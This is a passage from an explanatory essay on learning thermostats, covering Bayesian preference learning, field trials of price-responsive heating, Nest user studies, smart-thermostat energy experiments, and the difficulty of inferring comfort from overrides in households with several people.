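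The program starts with a normal distribution over the unknown numbers and updates it by Bayes' rule, treating each answer as the best temperature plus a random error. With the simulation settings and 0°C outside, it initially predicts that the user will choose 21°C at a price of 10 and 19°C at a price of 30. If the user asks for 19°C at a price of 10, the estimate for that price falls to 19.25°C rather than 19°C, because the answer may contain an error. The estimate for a price of 30 falls to 14.75°C, because the user might be very keen to save. If the user then asks for 18°C at a price of 30, the two estimates become 19.8°C and 17.7°C. The program now estimates that this user prefers about 20.9°C and is about as sensitive to price as the average person.

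### One question a day

Shann and Seuken limit the program to one question a day because they want a thermostat that people would be willing to use. This limit makes it hard to decide when to ask, since asking at a later energy price that day may produce a more useful answer. The simulated heating program of 2019 instead applied a penalty to each question.

The program has a model of how prices move, with peaks around 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. and random changes in between. It works backwards from the last time step of the day. For every earlier time step and every possible price, it compares asking now with the average result of waiting.

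While the program waits to ask the user a question, the thermostat may heat the home to the wrong temperature. Suppose that asking now would leave a total expected loss of 10 units. Asking an hour later would get a more informative answer and leave an expected loss of only 9 units from then on, but the user would lose 2 units during the hour, for a total of 11. The program should therefore ask now, although it would wait if it chose the time only by how informative the answer would be.

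Shann and Seuken tested their system on simulated users, running 100 trials of 30 days under each set of conditions. In most conditions, the rule that minimised expected loss of utility did significantly better than asking at random or asking for the most information, and it was never worse. Its advantage shrank as answers became noisier. The simulated users always answered, and their preferences followed the same formula the program was fitting.

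### Three thermostats in thirty homes

Researchers in Southampton and Zurich then tested the learner in real homes. *It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) describes how households lived with it, and *Save Money or Feel Cozy?* (Shann, Alan and colleagues, 2017) reports a field experiment evaluating a thermostat that learns heating preferences.

For *It is too Hot*, 30 UK households heated their homes with an experimental thermostat for four weeks in February and March 2015. The price of heating changed every half hour, ranging from 5 to 35 pence, and followed real market prices from the year before. The researchers gave each household a £100 budget, deducted the cost of running the boiler, and let the household keep the rest.

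The researchers assigned ten households to each of three designs. The manual thermostat had four sliders, which set the temperature at four price levels. The direct learning thermostat updated its model whenever someone pressed the plus or minus button, then heated to the model's new estimate. The indirect learning thermostat heated to exactly the temperature the user entered, then returned to the model's estimate after an hour. All three had a schedule and a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the program learned.

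| Average per household | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes on the home page | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Uses of the boost button | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Spending from the £100 | £55 | £55 | £30 |
| Demand response | 36% | 34% | 47% |

Households with the indirect thermostat spent £25 less, but spending varied widely within the groups (the standard deviations were £22, £33 and £15), and the researchers found no significant differences between the designs on any measure. Differences in insulation and daily routines could easily produce a gap of this size among ten homes. The field test therefore shows that people could live with automatic responses to price, but it does not show that learning saved them money.

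The interviews with 26 of the households are more informative. Everyone was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, and most felt in control. According to the University of Southampton, people were ready to accept a four-degree reduction to save money. Some found their limits by accident. One teacher thought the heating had broken, then discovered that the price had reached 35 pence, and only then raised the temperature setting for the highest price.

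People with the direct thermostat sometimes had to press a button four times to move the setting by half a degree, because the program averaged each press with its existing estimate. Averaging is statistically sensible but unusual in a thermostat. Repeated presses could also distort the estimate, since four in a row express one wish rather than four independent answers.

The indirect thermostat behaved more like an ordinary one, but its users more often misunderstood what it was learning. Several thought it matched temperatures to times of day, when it matched them to prices. Two of them were doctoral students in computer science, while an antiques dealer with the direct thermostat explained the learning correctly. Alan and colleagues suggest that seeing the learner's output directly may help people understand it.

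Users who misunderstand what the thermostat learns can give it misleading answers. Suppose someone wants 20°C in the evening, when energy costs 25 pence, and 17°C at night, when it costs 8 pence. They enter both temperatures, expecting the thermostat to remember the times. The version in these homes learned only from prices, so the two answers suggest that the person wants more warmth when energy is expensive. Two participants complained of problems like this. One wanted her home cooler at night whatever the price, and the other came home to an overheated house and thought, "Hell no. It's too hot!"

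Participants also expressed preferences in ways that the program ignored. A teacher moved her morning heating to 6 a.m. after noticing that energy was cheaper before 7. Others pressed the boost button when the price fell to 5 pence, although the designers had meant it for exceptions. When prices were high, people put on jumpers, fetched blankets or lit a wood-burning stove. Someone with a stove may accept a low setting because the stove keeps the room warm, so the learned comfort term would be wrong if the stove broke.

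### What the Nest misread

The Nest, which went on sale in 2011 for $249, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It does not ask users about prices. The original version took about a week to build a schedule from users' adjustments and then kept revising it. If its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours, it switched to an energy-saving temperature.

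Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought such a thermostat. Ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. Most people were satisfied overall, mainly because they could control the heating from a phone and the device was pleasant to use. People with regular routines often found that it learned their settings well enough. The learning caused more trouble in homes where people adjusted the temperature for reasons the thermostat could not detect.

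One man turned the temperature down for his visiting daughter, who was pregnant and disliked the heat, and his Nest thermostat added the change to its daily schedule. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he said. He was content with the Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

The Nest's motion sensor was sometimes wrong about whether anyone was home. One man was working at home when the house warmed to about 80°F because the thermostat had registered him as away. He switched off the away feature but still walked past the device every hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. Four of the ten households that kept diaries wasted energy at some point because the Nest failed to register that they were out.

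Users deliberately changed the data the Nest thermostat learned from. One erased a chaotic schedule and then limited himself to three adjustments a day so that the Nest would learn a simpler one. He also deleted the temporary changes it had stored. After that it stopped learning, and he could not work out why. A system that treats such adjustments as ordinary choices would draw the wrong conclusions about users' preferences, because people made them partly to control what it learned.

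Yang and Newman propose letting people flag exceptions, so that the system would not learn from a change made for a guest. People would have to press a button on unusual days instead of attending to the system every day. But they may not know at the time that a change is exceptional, or they may forget to flag it while looking after a guest.

The ease of adjusting the Nest could also reduce energy savings. Several people adjusted it for comfort, sometimes from bed, and the thermostat then repeated those settings every day. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019), an analysis of about 27,000 Ecobee thermostats, also found that about 60 per cent of manual changes increased energy use. People feel cold within minutes but don't feel waste, so a program that learns only from adjustments will get more evidence of discomfort than of unnecessary heating.

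### After the novelty

Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, revisited nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they installed the Nest. At first, people had studied their energy history and refined their schedules. By then, many could not remember when they had last looked, and only two participants said they still paid attention in order to save energy.

When the researchers asked people to look at their records, four of the nine households were surprised by what they saw. One man's air conditioning had been cooling his empty house to 80°F at weekends, although he let it reach 85°F on ordinary weekdays. He had never changed the original "away" setting. A woman believed that the Nest knew what temperatures her family liked at various times of day, but one of the family's two devices had no schedule at all. Another user said he trusted the thermostat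 because it was computerised and lit up when he put his hand near it.

These households were mostly affluent and interested in technology, so others might pay even less attention to their thermostats. In the manufacturer's records, the lack of corrections from these households would have looked like success, even though nobody was checking the thermostat.

ThermoCoach, an experimental system, suggests schedules and leaves the choice to the user. In a field deployment, it saved more energy than either manual programming or automation. Interviews with users suggest this was partly because its recommendations made an effective schedule easier to set up, introduced people to new ways of saving, and challenged their beliefs about how well they were already doing.

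Choosing between schedules is a comparison of policies, which suits people who cannot put a number on comfort. It also gives the program a clearer signal than an adjustment, because the user knows that the choice will apply every day. But the energy saving does not prove that the chosen schedules matched people's preferences, because people would also save energy if they accepted an efficient suggestion out of convenience.

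### Why two large experiments disagree

*Thermostat wars?* (2019) cites earlier estimates that scheduled temperature changes could save up to 14 per cent of a home's heating energy and up to 17 per cent of its cooling energy. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues tested whether smart thermostats save energy in practice, using field experiments that the companies Opower and Honeywell ran with a large Californian utility. The experiments installed smart thermostats in a random subset of households. In more than 16 million readings of electricity and gas use over 18 months, the researchers found little evidence that the thermostats affected energy use.

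Brandon and colleagues used records of almost four million events to trace the missing savings to how people used the thermostats. The engineering estimates are based on households that comply perfectly. For example, a schedule that lowers the temperature by four degrees for eight hours a night saves 32 degree-hours. If the new phone app also leads people to heat the house one degree more for the other 16 hours, half of that saving is lost, and at two degrees more, all of it is lost.

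Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2023) report a more favourable result in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*. According to Georgia Tech (2024), the study covered more than 2,100 Ecobee thermostat users in the Toronto area who had agreed to share their data. In 2019, the researchers encouraged randomly selected households to switch on a feature that responds to the time-of-day price of electricity, for example by cooling the house before the price rises. The feature reduced air conditioning use during the most expensive afternoon hours, and people seldom overrode it.

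People who switch on such a feature may already be keener to save, and random encouragement deals with this self-selection. Suppose 40 per cent of the encouraged group switch it on, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and the encouraged group's afternoon use is 3 per cent lower on average. If the encouragement affects use only through the feature, the extra 30 per cent of households account for the whole difference, so the feature reduced their use by 3/0.3 = 10 per cent. The Behavioural Insights Team (2017) describes an evaluation of the Nest with a related design, which compares about 10,000 homes offered an energy-saving feature, whether or not they accepted, with matched homes that were not offered it.

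The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Brandon and colleagues tested whether a new thermostat reduces total energy use, while Blonz and colleagues tested whether an extra feature on an existing thermostat reduces use at expensive times. A house cooled at noon instead of 4 p.m. may use as much electricity as before and still cost less to supply.

The users' tasks also differed. The Californian households had a general-purpose device, and any saving depended on how they set it each day, whereas the Toronto households had to make only one decision, and the saving then continued unless somebody intervened. People who rarely touch their thermostats would save little with the Californian device and a good deal with the Toronto one. The Toronto participants had also chosen to own a smart thermostat and share their data, so they may have been more comfortable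 with automation than the average household.

### What a missing override means

In Toronto, the feature raised temperatures above people's preferred level mainly in homes where somebody was usually in during the day. Because overrides were rare, Blonz and colleagues conclude that these customers were willing to accept a little discomfort for the savings. But the customers might instead not have cared about the extra warmth, or not have noticed what the thermostat was doing.

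Suppose the discomfort of a warm afternoon is worth L to a household, the feature saves S, and overriding takes effort worth E. A household that notices the change should override it only if

L > S + E.

Suppose a temperature change saves a household 50 cents each afternoon (S), and the effort of overriding it is worth 30 cents to the household (E). If the household notices the change and does not override it, the lost comfort (L) is worth at most 80 cents. The household could still be worse off. If L is 70 cents, it loses 20 cents every afternoon, which is too little to justify getting up to override the change. If the household does not notice the change, the lack of an override gives no information about L.

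The same override rate can therefore mean different things. If everyone notices a change and 5 per cent of households override it, the other 95 per cent have knowingly left it in place. If only 10 per cent notice, half of those who knew about it objected. Overrides can also be common. By one estimate, users adjust nearly 39 per cent of demand-response events, in which a utility signals thermostats to cut back for a few hours.

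Whether households lower their heating in an emergency can depend on whether the request gets their attention. On 30 January 2019, during extreme cold, a fire at a gas storage facility threatened Michigan's gas supply. Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, compared Ecobee thermostat records from Michigan with those from four neighbouring states. At about 2:30 p.m., the utility asked for lower settings through emails, social media and the news. By late evening, only an extra 0.4 per cent of households had lowered their thermostats to 65°F or below. At 10:30 p.m., the state sent an alert to mobile phones. Compliance began to rise within five minutes and rose by as much as 20 percentage points.

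For eight hours, then, the records of many willing households looked the same as those of unwilling ones. The alert also carried the state's authority and named a target, so its effect did not come only from drawing people's attention. The target changed how people responded. Households that normally kept their homes at 67 to 71°F lowered their settings by about 30 per cent more than those at 63 to 65°F, some of whom may have felt they were already doing enough.

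In the analysis of 27,000 thermostats, half of the occupants who overrode a thermostat's change did so within about 30 minutes, and people acted sooner when they were more uncomfortable. These times don't show how many others were uncomfortable but did nothing. In a long trial of automated heating in three homes, people's vigilance about keeping their preferred conditions was a better indicator of overrides than how far the temperature was from comfortable. A learner that ignores differences in vigilance will overestimate the discomfort of watchful people and underestimate that of busy people.

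Even an override is an imprecise measure of preference. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* cites research finding that about 30 per cent of people believe a thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting heats the house faster. Someone who wants 21°C may therefore turn the dial to 26°C, then turn it down later. A program that records 26°C as the preferred temperature is wrong, because the person chose that setting out of a mistaken belief about how heating works.

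Designers could measure inattention directly. On a random half of afternoons, the thermostat could send a message that it has reduced the cooling, with a button to cancel. If overrides rise from 5 per cent to 20 per cent on those days, at least 15 per cent of households had been putting up with a reduction they would rather have cancelled. The button also makes overriding easier, so a separate test would need to vary the message and the button independently to distinguish inattention from inconvenience.

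Another approach is to ask for consent beforehand. Eight households lived for 6 to 18 months with a prototype that moved a heat pump's running times to cheaper hours, within limits the users set. They saved between 6.8 and 16.9 per cent on price and found the arrangement convenient, although the design sometimes conflicted with how they used their heating. A limit is easier to interpret than silence because somebody had to choose it, but it can become outdated.

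Alan (2016), in *People's Interaction with Future Autonomous Energy Systems*, tested a more flexible form of consent with Tariff Agent, a program that picks the cheapest electricity tariff each day. Users could let it act alone, have it act semi-autonomously or receive only suggestions, and they could change this setting at any time. In the longer of two field tests, with 12 households over 42 days, people stayed engaged despite the program's occasional mistakes and tended to take responsibility for bad outcomes. This suggests they saw delegating as their own decision, which is better evidence of consent than the fact that a user didn't override the program. It also means users may blame themselves for a fault in the program.

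### One thermostat for several people

All of these programs learn one set of preferences per home, but most homes contain more than one person. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 541 studies and identified a tension between personalising heating and negotiating it. Comfort at home depends partly on each person's body, but also on norms, empathy and bargaining within the household. The man who turned the temperature down for his daughter was acting on her preference, so a model of his own comfort would not have predicted the change.

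A learner that treats every adjustment as a noisy answer from one person gives more influence to whoever adjusts the thermostat most. Suppose Ann prefers 19°C and Ben prefers 22°C, and Ben makes five adjustments for each of Ann's. The average of their settings is 21.5°C. If each person's discomfort grows with the square of the deviation, as in Shann and Seuken's model, the temperature that minimises their total discomfort is

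T = (b₁T₁ + b₂T₂)/(b₁ + b₂),

where T₁ and T₂ are their preferred temperatures and b₁ and b₂ measure how much they mind deviations. If they mind equally, the result is 20.5°C. If Ann minds three times as much as Ben, it is 19.75°C. The number of adjustments reveals none of this, because Ann may be out more often, may dislike the app or may have given up arguing.

The person who installs the system can also decide whose adjustments count. In Yang and Newman's study, 18 of the 19 people mainly in charge of the thermostat were men. One father set the schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family. He thought they chose needlessly extreme temperatures and forgot to change them before going out. He may have been right about the waste, but the schedule reflected his judgement rather than the household's.

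A program could ask each person separately and combine the answers, but Ben could exaggerate, and somebody would have to decide whose answers count most, as when stakeholders negotiate the weights for a robot. When the heating responds to prices, the burden also falls unevenly, because a parent at home on a weekday afternoon puts up with the discomfort while everyone in the household shares the saving.

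Some disagreements don't need a compromise temperature. If Ben feels cold only when he sits still in the evening, heating one room for two hours may suit him and Ann better than 20.5°C everywhere. He can also put on a jumper, while Ann has fewer ways to cool down in a warm room. A program that has only the thermostat setting cannot suggest either solution, so it would need them to report who is uncomfortable, where and when.
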